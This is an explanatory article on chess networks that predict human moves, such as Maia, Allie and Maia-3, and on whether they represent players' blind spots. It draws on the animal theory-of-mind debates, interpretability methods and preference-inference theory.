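# Predicting human moves and attributing mental states in game-playing networks

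## Two ways to describe a network that predicts human moves

A human-move predictor is a neural network trained on records of human games to output the probability that a person plays each legal move in a given position. Most of the research concerns chess, because huge numbers of people play it online and the sites record every move, both players' ratings and usually their clock times. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on adding search to human-like play, describes a similar network for the Go program KataGo that predicts moves for a chosen strength and historical era. Developers use these predictors to build practice opponents and coaching tools, and to flag games that look too strong for a person.

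People make mistakes, so a network that predicts their moves well has to predict their mistakes too. It may do this only by fitting a distribution over moves, or it may also represent something about the player, such as what the player believes, plans or has overlooked.

### Training on human games

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) set the pattern for later work with a family of chess networks called Maia. The networks predict the move a human will play, whereas most earlier work in computer chess aimed to find the best move. Each of the nine networks was trained on 12 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, between players in one narrow band of strength.

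Strength here means a player's rating, which estimates skill from game results. Under the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above the opponent is expected to average $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ points per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76. Both ratings change after each game, and they change more when the result is surprising. Lichess uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2. When Maia appeared, the average Lichess rating was 1525 and 5 percent of players were below 1000, so a player rated 1100 was below average but above the weakest 5 percent.

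Every predictor takes in some form of the position, but the designs otherwise differ. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) merged the nine networks into one, which takes the current board and the rating bands of both players. Giving a network a rating so that it predicts the moves of players at that rating is called skill conditioning. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also takes the seven previous positions. Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 ("weak") and one for 5000 ("strong"), so a rating of 1100 is 78 percent weak and 22 percent strong.

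Other designs take in more of the game. Allie, the predictor from *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), processes a whole game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. The network in *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) takes as input the last 20 moves, the time control and the share of the clock remaining. The network in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) receives both players' clocks and the time taken for each of the last eight half-moves.

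The network trains on one recorded move at a time. It gives every move a raw score, called a logit, and the program converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, which together form the network's policy. Otter, for instance, removes illegal moves before this conversion. If the person in the record played move $m$, the penalty is $-\log p(m)$, which is larger the lower the probability the network gave $m$. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to more examples. Otter's training set holds 6.1 billion positions. Some networks have other outputs with their own penalties. Allie, for example, also predicts who will win and how many seconds the person will think.

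If many players face the same position with the same inputs, the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often those players choose each move. The network therefore learns to predict the choices of a population, and *Matilda* points out that such networks capture players at a skill level but not how an individual departs from it. The records contain moves, results, ratings and clock times, but nothing about what the players saw or intended. If a network comes to represent such things, it does so because they help it predict the moves.

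Networks trained by self-play learn from their own games rather than human ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, start with a network that moves at random. The network plays against itself with the help of a tree search, which tries out possible continuations. It then learns to predict the moves the search favored and the result of the game, and the improved network plays the next round. The network soon stops predicting a move that loses the queen, because the search finds the refutation. A network trained on human games learns to predict the same move about as often as people play it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept AlphaZero's general network design but trained on human games, and they left out the tree search when making predictions because the search made the predictions worse. They also found that limiting a conventional engine to a shallower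 search makes it play worse but does not make it a better match for weak players in particular.

### A missed knight fork

In one example of a mistake, White is rated 1100 and has castled. The white king is on g1 behind pawns on f2, g3 and h2, the queen is on d1, and a black knight is on e5. The queen guards f3, one of the squares the knight can reach, along the diagonal. White then moves the queen to d2, perhaps to clear the back rank for the rooks, which leaves f3 unguarded. The knight moves to f3, where it checks the king and attacks the queen.

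This is a knight fork, a single knight move that attacks two valuable pieces. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, explains that forks of king and queen are so strong because White has to deal with the check, which lets the knight take the queen. Moving the queen to e2 would have kept f3 guarded.

Suppose a human-move predictor gives a mistaken queen move to d2 a probability of 30 percent when the rating input is 1100, and 5 percent when it is 1900. (The figures are invented.) Only the rating differs between the two cases, not the board or the network's weights. Litman uses this kind of comparison in Maia-3, varying the rating from 700 to 2500. What has the network learned that makes it give the mistake a higher probability for the weaker player?

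The simplest description, the frequency account, is that the network has learned how often players at this level make mistakes in positions of this sort. This is certainly true of some predictors. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) divided Lichess players into seven skill groups and used each group's games to estimate how likely each move is, given the few moves before it. Their models use at most four half-moves of history and are "oblivious to the game state", so they sometimes propose illegal moves. Such a model can predict the queen move because 1100-rated players often play it after that sequence, without representing a knight on e5 at all. A neural network that takes the board as input can generalise far better, to positions that nobody has played before, and still have learned only a sophisticated estimate of error rates. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg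 trained a separate network of roughly this type to output the probability that the next move will be a blunder, which they define as a move that lowers the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. This output gives the risk of a mistake but does not identify the fact that the player will overlook.

On what can be called the weighting account, the network's internal numbers contain a signal that the knight can fork king and queen from f3. At a rating of 1900, this signal lowers the probability of the queen move. At 1100, it is still present but has little effect on the output. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism of this kind for Maia-2 and tests it against the possibility that a low rating makes the network encode less about the position. Both hypotheses concern what the network encodes about the board and how it uses that information,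 and neither requires the network to represent anything about the player's mind.

The blind-spot account does require this. A blind spot is a fact about the position that the player fails to notice or take into account, and on this account the network has a variable whose content is "this player has not seen the fork". It is a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. The prediction then runs through it:

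$$P(\text{move}) = P(\text{unseen})\,P(\text{move}\mid\text{unseen}) + P(\text{seen})\,P(\text{move}\mid\text{seen})$$

If 60 percent of players at this rating miss the fork, half of those play the queen to d2, and nobody who sees the fork does, then the share of players who make the move is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, which is again 30 percent.

The variable seems unnecessary for predicting a single move, but it would be useful for other predictions. A player who has not seen the fork will probably move the queen quickly, while one who has seen it may stop to look for another square, so the variable could also help predict thinking time. Or suppose Black misses the fork too and pushes a pawn. In the simplified example, only a player who had not seen the fork would have put the queen on d2, so it should now be nearly certain that White had not seen it. There is then little reason to expect White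 to move the queen to safety next turn.

This account is easy to confuse with the weighting account, since in both the fork counts for less at 1100. In the weighting account, a general discount on tactical signals at low ratings applies to every player at that rating and affects the choice of move. A blind-spot variable concerns a particular player and a particular fork, can change as the game provides new evidence, and should affect several forecasts together. A network could contain both or something in between, which is part of what makes the question hard.

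The frequency and weighting accounts both describe action prediction, in which a network predicts what a person will do from the situation and past behaviour, without a variable for the person's mental state. The blind-spot account describes mental-state attribution, in which the network represents the person's belief, goal, plan or lack of awareness as a separate variable and uses it to predict behaviour.

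### Beliefs on an open board

Saying which mental states there are to attribute in chess takes some care, because both players see every piece. White can hardly be wrong about where the knight stands, but can be wrong about what follows from it. The false belief in the example is "my queen is safe on d2", and anyone who looks at the board long enough can find out that it is false. A blind spot in chess is normally a failure to work out or notice something in plain view.

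Plans are harder to observe. For example, the board does not show whether White moved the queen in order to bring a rook to d1 behind it. Tang and colleagues left earlier positions out of Maia-2, reasoning that in a game of perfect information the current position in theory contains everything needed for a decision. That is true for finding a good move, but it is less clear for predicting a person's move. Monroe and colleagues put history back into Maia-3 partly because "players form plans, reveal weaknesses".

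Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a player can reason well and still be wrong. For example, a player with two kings may conclude from the betting that the opponent is bluffing when the opponent holds two aces. Paying closer attention to the table would not have corrected this belief, because the aces were hidden. Poker players can also have blind spots like those in chess, such as failing to notice that the shared cards make a flush possible. So "the player does not know" can mean that the information was unavailable or that the player did not use it, and a network may represent one of these kinds of ignorance without representing the other.

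A rating is a trait, not a belief or a blind spot. It summarizes results over many games and stays the same throughout a game, whatever the player notices. White is rated 1100 before the queen move and still 1100 a second later, when White lets go of the piece and sees the fork. The same player spots some forks and misses others, and players rated 1900 miss some too. One could estimate how likely a blind spot is from the rating and the position together, but giving a network the rating does not show that it makes this estimate. The same caution applies to the clock, which is a circumstance of the game rather than a trait of the player.

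The distinction matters for manipulation, meaning influence on a person's choices that serves the influencer's objective and bypasses the person's informed judgement. Suppose a program is designed to capture White's queen and can reach positions like the one above in several ways. Would it need to represent what White fails to see, or would accurate probabilities for White's replies be enough? If both kinds of model can lead a person into a mistake, does representing what the person overlooks give the model's user any further power, for instance over people or situations that the training data did not cover?

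### Looking inside a network

Telling the two accounts apart requires methods that examine a network's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute between input and output. Four such methods are very common.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For example, a researcher can collect activations for many positions, label each position by whether a knight fork is available, and train the classifier to predict the label. This doesn't change the network, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to "thermometers". A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns.

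An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to see how its output changes. Ablation is an intervention that removes part of the computation. Litman ablates Maia-3's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares of the board. He subtracts the output of each of the 128 heads in turn and records how far the logit of the forking move shifts. A large shift means that the head contributes to that prediction.

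Steering is an intervention that adds or amplifies a feature in a network's activations. Many features of the input correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space, and researchers can push the activations along such a direction while the network runs. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes this for language models. In the chess example, researchers would strengthen the "fork on f3" direction while keeping the rating at 1100, and check whether the probability of the queen move falls.

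To probe or steer for a fork, somebody first has to think of forks. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told which ones to find. It is a small additional network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of many possible features, of which only a few may be active at once, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from them. Its training penalty has one part for errors in the rebuilding and another for using too many features:

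$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one, $a$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. Researchers then inspect the positions that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature. Using a closely related method, Monroe and colleagues found features in Maia-3 that respond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. The rebuilt activation always loses some information, and sometimes a lot. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a test on the language model GPT-4 in which researchers replaced real activations with ones rebuilt from 16 million features. The model's performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. If a sparse autoencoder finds no feature for "this player has not seen the fork",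 the network may still have such a variable in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

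## Why observed behaviour alone leaves the question open

A network's predictions alone cannot show whether it represents a player's mind, which is a reason to look inside it. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about chimpanzees since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to attribute mental states to itself and others. A chimpanzee that correctly predicts what a rival will do may represent what the rival sees and knows, or it may just have learned how rivals behave in various circumstances. The animal cannot explain its reasoning, so researchers have looked for situations in which a chimpanzee that represents minds would act differently from one that has only learned patterns of behaviour. Such situations have proved surprisingly hard to find.

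### The logical problem

The best-known experiments rely on the fact that low-ranking chimpanzees avoid food that a dominant one is likely to take. In a 2001 study, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello kept a subordinate and a dominant on opposite sides of an enclosure with two barriers. A person put food behind one barrier, on the subordinate's side. The subordinate always watched, but the dominant's door was sometimes closed. The researchers then released both animals, giving the subordinate a head start. Heyes (2014) summarises the results in *Animal mindreading*. Subordinates were more likely to get the food if the dominant's door had been closed, or if the person moved the food while it was closed. They also did better when a different dominant, which had not watched, replaced the first.

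Hare and his colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand something about the link between seeing and knowing. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that a simpler rule would produce the same behaviour: a dominant that was present and facing the food when it was hidden will probably go after it. The rule also covers the trials in which another dominant replaced the first, because only the first was present when the food was hidden.

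Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what comes next. They argue that chimpanzees could make such predictions without attributing mental states. A chimpanzee can't directly observe that another animal sees something, so it would have to infer this from observable signs, such as open eyes, the direction of the head and the absence of a barrier. It would also have to know what animals in that state tend to do. But with that knowledge, it could predict the behaviour directly from the signs. They argue that better-controlled experiments would not help, because each control introduces another observable difference that would itself need to be controlled for.

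The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the two hypotheses as causal chains, which Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, reproduces. D is the dominant and S the subordinate:

- Mind-reading: D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's mind → S's behaviour
- Behaviour-reading: D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's behaviour

Another philosopher, Robert Lurz, turned the argument into a general method for replacing any mind-reading explanation. One lists the observable cues on which the animal would base its attribution, then puts those cues in place of the attribution. Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, gives the example of a child who predicts that her dog will run after a bone. She may think that the dog sees the bone and that it chases bones it sees. Or she may notice that its eyes are open with nothing between them and the bone,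 and have learned that it chases bones in those circumstances. Both explanations lead to the same prediction. Philosophers call this the logical problem because the method seems to work for any experiment.

The same argument applies, almost unchanged, to the missed knight fork. One explanation of a correct forecast is that the network computes from the position and the rating that White has not seen the fork, and uses this to predict the queen move. The other is that it predicts the move directly from the position and the rating.

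### Tests meant to separate the two

Sober proposed looking at two tasks together. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees stealing food from a person preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. If both preferences come from a single belief about what the person will notice, an animal that passes one test should be more likely to pass the other. Two separately learned rules, one about tunnels and one about noise, would not produce this correlation once the stimuli are taken into account.

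Andrews doubts that this works. A behaviour-reader could also have a single concept that covers both cases, such as detection. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, and a chimpanzee could learn that it keeps its food when rivals do not detect it, whether by sight or by sound. A correlation would then be evidence of some shared variable but would not show that the variable is about a mind. The same doubt applies to chess networks. A variable for "has not seen the fork" should affect forecasts of both the next move and the thinking time, but so should a variable for "is playing in a hurry".

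*Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) proposed what became known as the goggles test. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair is opaque and the other is see-through, but from a distance they differ only in the colour of their rims. Before the test, the chimpanzee never sees anyone else wear them. In a separate task, it learns to take advice about where food is hidden from a trainer who was in the room during the hiding, and to ignore one who had left. Finally, both trainers stay in the room while food is hidden, each wearing one of the pairs. A chimpanzee with the concept of seeing should follow the trainer in the see-through goggles. It has never observed how people behave in either pair, so it seems to have no basis for a behavioural rule. Povinelli and Vonk, though sceptical, recommended a version with buckets and wrote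 that success would make them highly confident that the animal was representing sight.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the idea with a test of false belief. They randomly assigned 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans to two groups. Each ape spent a few minutes watching a person move objects behind a white cloth barrier. The barrier was opaque for one group and see-through at close range for the other, but both kinds looked the same from afar. All the apes then watched the same video while a camera tracked their eyes. In the video, a man sees a character in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, and then he goes behind the barrier. The character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes for six seconds.

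If the apes apply their own experience to the man, those that know the barrier as opaque should expect him to search the first box, where he wrongly believes the object still is. Those that know it as see-through should have no particular expectation, since he could have watched the object disappear. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach. The opaque group spent relatively more time looking at the first box than the see-through group did (P = 0.033). Its looking was also above chance, while the see-through group's was at chance. The other planned measure, which box the apes looked at first, did not differ significantly between the groups, with 7 of 13 apes in the opaque group and 6 of 17 in the see-through group looking at the first box first (P = 0.46). The researchers also switched from black to white barriers partway through and analysed only the white-barrier trials.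 The result is therefore suggestive but not strong. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a similar test.

A behavioural rule could explain even a much stronger result. Kano and colleagues point out that the apes may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight and then applied what they already knew about how others behave around such barriers. Andrews suggests instead that a chimpanzee that wears the opaque goggles may learn that a wearer cannot do things, without thinking about sight.

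Lurz designed a test to get round such objections. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that the dominant takes yellow bananas but ignores fake orange ones, and separately learns that a red transparent screen makes yellow objects look orange. The test is whether the subordinate then treats a real banana behind the red screen as safe to take, because the dominant will see it as orange. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, shows that Lurz's recipe also applies to this test. The subordinate could class "yellow object behind a red screen" with "orange object in the open", because both seem to offer the same opportunities for action, and then expect the dominant to behave the same way towards both.

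### Replies to the sceptics

Buckner concludes that the problem comes from the notion of representation and has little to do with chimpanzees. People recognise cows by their shape, mooing and smell. A sceptic could insist that the human concept "cow" is about those cues, since a horse in a good enough cow costume would fool anyone. Most people would reject this, but they would need to explain how a concept can be about the animal and not just the evidence for it, and their explanation may also allow that chimpanzees represent seeing. Buckner favours an account adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which the test is whether an animal tends to pick up new cues because they indicate the same underlying thing. For a network, the question is what an internal state must do to count as a representation, which matters for the design of probes and interventions.

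Andrews goes further and rejects the sharp division between knowing about behaviour and knowing about minds. On her view, grasping the right pattern in another animal's behaviour is sometimes the same as grasping its mental state, so mind-reading need not be an extra step. If she is right, a network variable that tracked exactly when players overlook forks, and guided the network's forecasts accordingly, would represent a blind spot whether or not anyone described it in mental terms. Researchers would still have to find out whether the network has such a variable.

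In one of her two replies to the logical problem, *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, the philosopher of science Marta Halina (2015) argues that it is a case of a puzzle Carl Hempel described in 1958. If a theory uses unobservable things to connect one set of observations with another, it can always be replaced by a law that connects the observations directly. Physicists don't reject electrons for that reason. No single experiment can rule out the direct law, but a varied set of experiments can make it implausible if their cues have nothing in common except the mental state they indicate.

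The second reply, which Halina makes in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, is that results can fit a hypothesis without supporting it. If a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more, the readings fit the claim that the runner lost no more than half a kilogram. They are not good evidence for it, because they would have been the same if the runner had lost 800 grams. They do support the claim that the runner lost less than five kilograms, because the scale would have shown a loss that large. A test is "severe" if it would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false had it been false. Halina argues that, by this standard, the chimpanzee experiments tested mind-reading severely, since each could have failed, but did not test behaviour-reading, because its defenders supply the rule after seeing the result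 and can accommodate either outcome.

Heyes similarly criticises rules that psychologists invent by speculation alone. She wants alternatives based on known processes, such as attention and memory. In one experiment, people counted dots on a screen more slowly when some of the dots were behind a human figure, which looked like evidence that people automatically track what others see. An arrow in place of the figure slowed them just as much, which suggests that the figure simply directed their attention.

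These replies have some force for animals, but less for networks. For a human-move predictor, the behaviour-reading alternative has the independent support that Heyes and Halina ask for, and need not be invented after the fact. Training rewards accurate predictions however the network arrives at them, and the predictors that Zhong and colleagues built work from frequencies alone. By Halina's standard, a high prediction score is also weak evidence of mental-state attribution, because a network with no variable for the player's awareness could get the same score.

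### The same problem in probabilities

A little algebra makes the logical problem exact. Let $a$ be the player's move, $s$ the position, $h$ the history of the game and $m$ the player's mental state. The earlier formula for the unseen fork then takes a general form:

$$p(a\mid s,h)=\sum_m p(a\mid s,m)\,p(m\mid h)$$

Summing over $m$ leaves an expression that depends only on $s$ and $h$, which makes it a policy. This policy and the latent model give every recorded move the same probability, so they have the same training loss. More games of the same kind cannot favour one over the other.

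Conversely, any policy can be rewritten as a latent model. Let $m$ be the state "about to play $a$", with the same probability that the policy gives $a$, and let the player always play the move that $m$ specifies. This model fits perfectly but is useless as a theory of the player. The equivalence concerns only how well the two forms can fit. It doesn't determine which one a network of limited size learns from limited data, which may depend on which is easier to reach in training.

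The two can come apart when something changes $m$ from outside. Suppose Black threatens a knight fork and it is White's turn. White has seen the threat with probability 0.3. A player who has seen it defends 95 percent of the time, and one who hasn't defends 10 percent of the time, by luck. The overall probability of a defence is

$$0.3\times 0.95+0.7\times 0.10=0.355$$

A policy trained on many such positions will also learn the figure of 35.5 percent.

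Suppose an onlooker says "watch out for the fork" before White moves. In the latent model, the warning sets $m$ to "seen", whatever the history, and the forecast rises to 95 percent. The policy has no input for a warning, so its forecast stays at 35.5 percent. Players in rated games are not allowed to take advice, so the records contain practically no examples of warnings to learn from. If a developer added an input for warnings, the policy's response to it would therefore be arbitrary.

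In a second case nobody gives a warning. White ignores the threat, Black fails to carry it out, and it is White's turn again. If players who have not seen a threat go on not seeing it, the ignored threat is strong evidence that White is unaware:

$$p(\text{seen}\mid\text{no defence})=\frac{0.3\times 0.05}{0.3\times 0.05+0.7\times 0.90}=\frac{0.015}{0.645}\approx 0.023$$

The probability that White defends this time is then $0.023\times 0.95+0.977\times 0.10$, or about 12 percent. (If players instead looked at the board afresh each turn, with the same chance of noticing, it would be 35.5 percent again.)

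The records include many players who ignored a threat and then had another chance to defend, and about 12 percent of them did. A policy that takes the game history as input can learn this rate by fitting frequencies, without representing awareness. Maia-3 and Allie both take in enough of the game to do this. A policy that takes only the current board as input must use one blended rate for new threats and threats White has already ignored, unless the board reveals which kind it is. A drop in a network's forecast from 35.5 to 12 percent therefore shows that it uses the history. The network may be tracking White's awareness, or it may have learned what usually happens after an ignored threat.

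Quite different latent models can also agree with each other. Suppose every player sees the threat, but 30 percent are cautious and defend 95 percent of the time, while the other 70 percent prefer to counterattack and defend only 10 percent of the time. The arithmetic is identical, with "cautious" in place of "has seen the threat", so the forecasts for every turn are identical too. But in this model, a warning would give players no new information.

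| Probability that White defends | Policy with history | Model of awareness | Model of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| After ignoring the threat once | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| First turn, after a warning | 35.5% (no input for it) | 95% | 35.5% |

So a network might well have a latent variable that persists from move to move and improves its forecasts without being about what the player has overlooked. The model of awareness may also be wrong about the effect of a warning. Its 95 percent figure comes from players who noticed the threat by themselves, and they are probably better on average than players who need a warning. Some warned players may see the fork and still not find a good defence. The model does make a definite forecast for a situation missing from the records, and an experiment with real warnings could prove that forecast wrong.

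Heyes wanted the goggles test to put the chimpanzee in a situation where it had never observed how others behave, so that it would have to base any prediction on something else, such as its own experience of the goggles. A network trained only on human games has no such experience and would have to combine what it learned from other positions. Some game-playing programs avoid the problem of relying on behaviour alone because their designers build in a variable for beliefs, which researchers can read and change directly.

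### Preferences and rationality

The confusion between awareness and style is an instance of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether one can work out what people want from what they do without knowing in advance how rational they are. They modelled a person as a reward function $R$, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$ (a function, not a probability), which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and oversights. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

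Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. To prove it, they choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so more observation would not help.

One might hope to rule out such silly planners by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails as well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any compatible pair has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come very close to that limit:

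- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the lowest reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed.

A sensible account of a person, with realistic goals and realistic biases, is likely to be more complicated than any of these. Reversing both the goals and the planner gives a mirror image of nearly the same length. In chess, the sensible account of a player rated 1100 is that the player wants to win and often misses forks. In the mirror image, the player wants to lose and is bad at losing, and the moves are exactly the same. The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is very short.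 Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the language is a reasonable one, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

Guessing a person's reward function wrong can have serious practical consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a machine that acts for a person without knowing the reward function. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall in reward is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

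One way to address this is to add assumptions that the behaviour itself does not supply, for instance about what people want or which of their choices are mistakes. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. In chess, one such assumption is easy to make, because nearly everyone who plays a rated game wants to win. This largely rules out the possibility that a player is trying to lose, but it doesn't fully separate what the player noticed from how they prefer to play. A player who sees a fork but wrongly believes that a counterattack is stronger also wants to win, and may make the same move as one who never saw the fork.

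The distinction between people's policy and their reward function also matters for manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine may be manipulating people, or overriding their preferences, when it pushes them into situations where their policy performs very badly by their own reward function. Establishing this requires knowing what the people want, which cannot be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions. But the machine may need only an accurate model of their policy to find those situations.

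### Having beliefs and representing someone else's

Some philosophers would say that this sets too high a standard for behavioural evidence. Daniel Dennett argued, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does. One of his standard examples was a chess computer. An opponent can best predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without considering its circuits. For Dennett, no further fact about the machinery would make the attribution true or false.

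Ned Block's best-known objection to views of this kind is in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine looks up what the other person has said so far and gives a stored reply. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking when they compiled the list. If he was right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

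A chess version of Block's machine would be a table that lists, for every possible game so far, how often people play each reply. It would predict human moves as well as anything could from the same information, but it would not represent forks or players. Defenders of Dennett's view often reply that no such machine could exist, and the number of possible games supports this. With roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, the first ten moves by each side alone allow about $35^{20}$, or $10^{31}$, sequences, far more than any training set holds. A network that predicts well in new positions must therefore use something more compact than a table. But that could be a set of facts about the board, weighted according to the rating, so the size argument does not show that the network represents the player's mind.

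Dennett and Block were mainly concerned with whether a system has beliefs of its own, which is a separate question from whether it represents somebody else's beliefs. One could follow Dennett and say that a chess network believes the knight can reach f3, since this helps predict its output, even if the network contains nothing about whether White has noticed. Conversely, a spreadsheet could store the probability that White has seen the fork, update it after every move by the formula above, and use it to forecast the next move. The spreadsheet would represent White's awareness, though hardly anyone would say that it believes anything.

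## What move-prediction scores and explicit models of thinking show

The standard score for a human-move predictor is its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the person played the move with the highest predicted probability. Maia-3 scores 57.1 percent on the most common test set. No predictor could get close to 100 percent, because people of the same strength choose differently in the same position. Suppose that in the knight-fork position 45 percent of players rated 1100 move the queen to e2, 30 percent move it to d2 and allow the fork, and the rest do something else. The best single guess is e2, and it is right only 45 percent of the time. Over many positions, the highest possible accuracy is the average popularity of the most popular move:

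$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a p(a\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is everything the network receives as input and $a$ is a move. Nobody knows this ceiling for chess, because most positions after the opening occur only once.

Accuracy also ignores everything except the top choice. A network that gave the move to d2 its true probability of 30 percent would score no better here than one that gave it zero, although only the first could help forecast the mistake. The logarithmic penalty used in training distinguishes them. Researchers often convert the average penalty into a "perplexity", the number of equally likely moves that would leave the same uncertainty. Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, against a previous best of 4.67.

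### From Maia to Maia-3

To test the first Maia networks, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drew 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands. They removed the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. Versions of the conventional engine Stockfish matched 33 to 41 percent of the remaining moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46 percent. Each Maia network did best on players rated at or slightly above those in its training games, with peak scores between 50.8 and 52.9 percent. Stockfish always matched strong players best, even when a shallow search made it play badly. So the Maia networks had learned something about how players at a particular level choose, beyond what makes a move good. But the levels overlap a lot, as the networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 picked the same move in 65 percent of positions.

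Maia-2 averaged 53.25 percent accuracy on a different test set, where the best single Maia network averaged 51.39 percent. Its predictions were also more consistent across ratings. The probability of the correct move should normally rise with the rating input. It rose without a reversal in 27 percent of sampled positions for Maia-2 and in 1 percent for the nine separate Maia networks.

Accuracies from different test sets are not comparable, since some positions are much easier to predict than others. Zhang and colleagues built the test set that most later work uses. It contains 884,049 positions from fast "blitz" games played in 2022, selected with the same two kinds of filter.

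| Predictor | Accuracy on the 2022 blitz positions |
|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The gain from 2020 to 2026 is therefore about five and a half points. Monroe and colleagues think predictors have reached a ceiling for weak and average players, whose moves are simple to model but inconsistent. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) provides some support. It compares several predictors on one random position from each of 4.8 million blitz games from April 2026. The largest Maia-3 network, which has sixteen times as many parameters as the smallest, scored 0.9 points higher than the smallest for players rated below 1000 and 2.7 points higher for players above 2200. The ChessMimic predictor, a set of small networks for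 fourteen rating bands, reached 56.2 percent overall and scored between the small and medium versions of Maia-3 in every band.

Whether a move is predictable depends on the inputs, so the moves a network can't predict aren't necessarily noise. If half the players at some level notice a fork and half don't, and nothing in the board, the rating or the history tells them apart, no network could predict from those inputs which players will notice it. Someone who knew what each player had noticed could predict their moves much better.

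Recent moves carry some of this information. Monroe and colleagues trained small versions of Maia-3 with different amounts of history. Accuracy rose from 54.0 percent with the current board alone to 55.4 percent with seven earlier positions, and using 31 earlier positions gave no further improvement. The improvement was largest for weak players. This could be because the network picks up on plans and oversights, which recent moves can reveal, or because it has simply learned that weak players tend to react to whichever piece the opponent just moved.

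### Why tree search made Maia worse

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also gave Maia a small tree search, with ten simulated continuations per move. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and a larger search made no further difference. In the knight-fork position, for example, the search tries the queen move to d2, finds the knight check on f3 and shifts towards a safer move, so it corrects the mistake it was supposed to predict.

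The same correction should help with players who would have found the knight check themselves. Allie searches longer where it predicts a person would think longer. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved accuracy by only 0.2 points overall, but that the improvement came from players rated 2300 and above.

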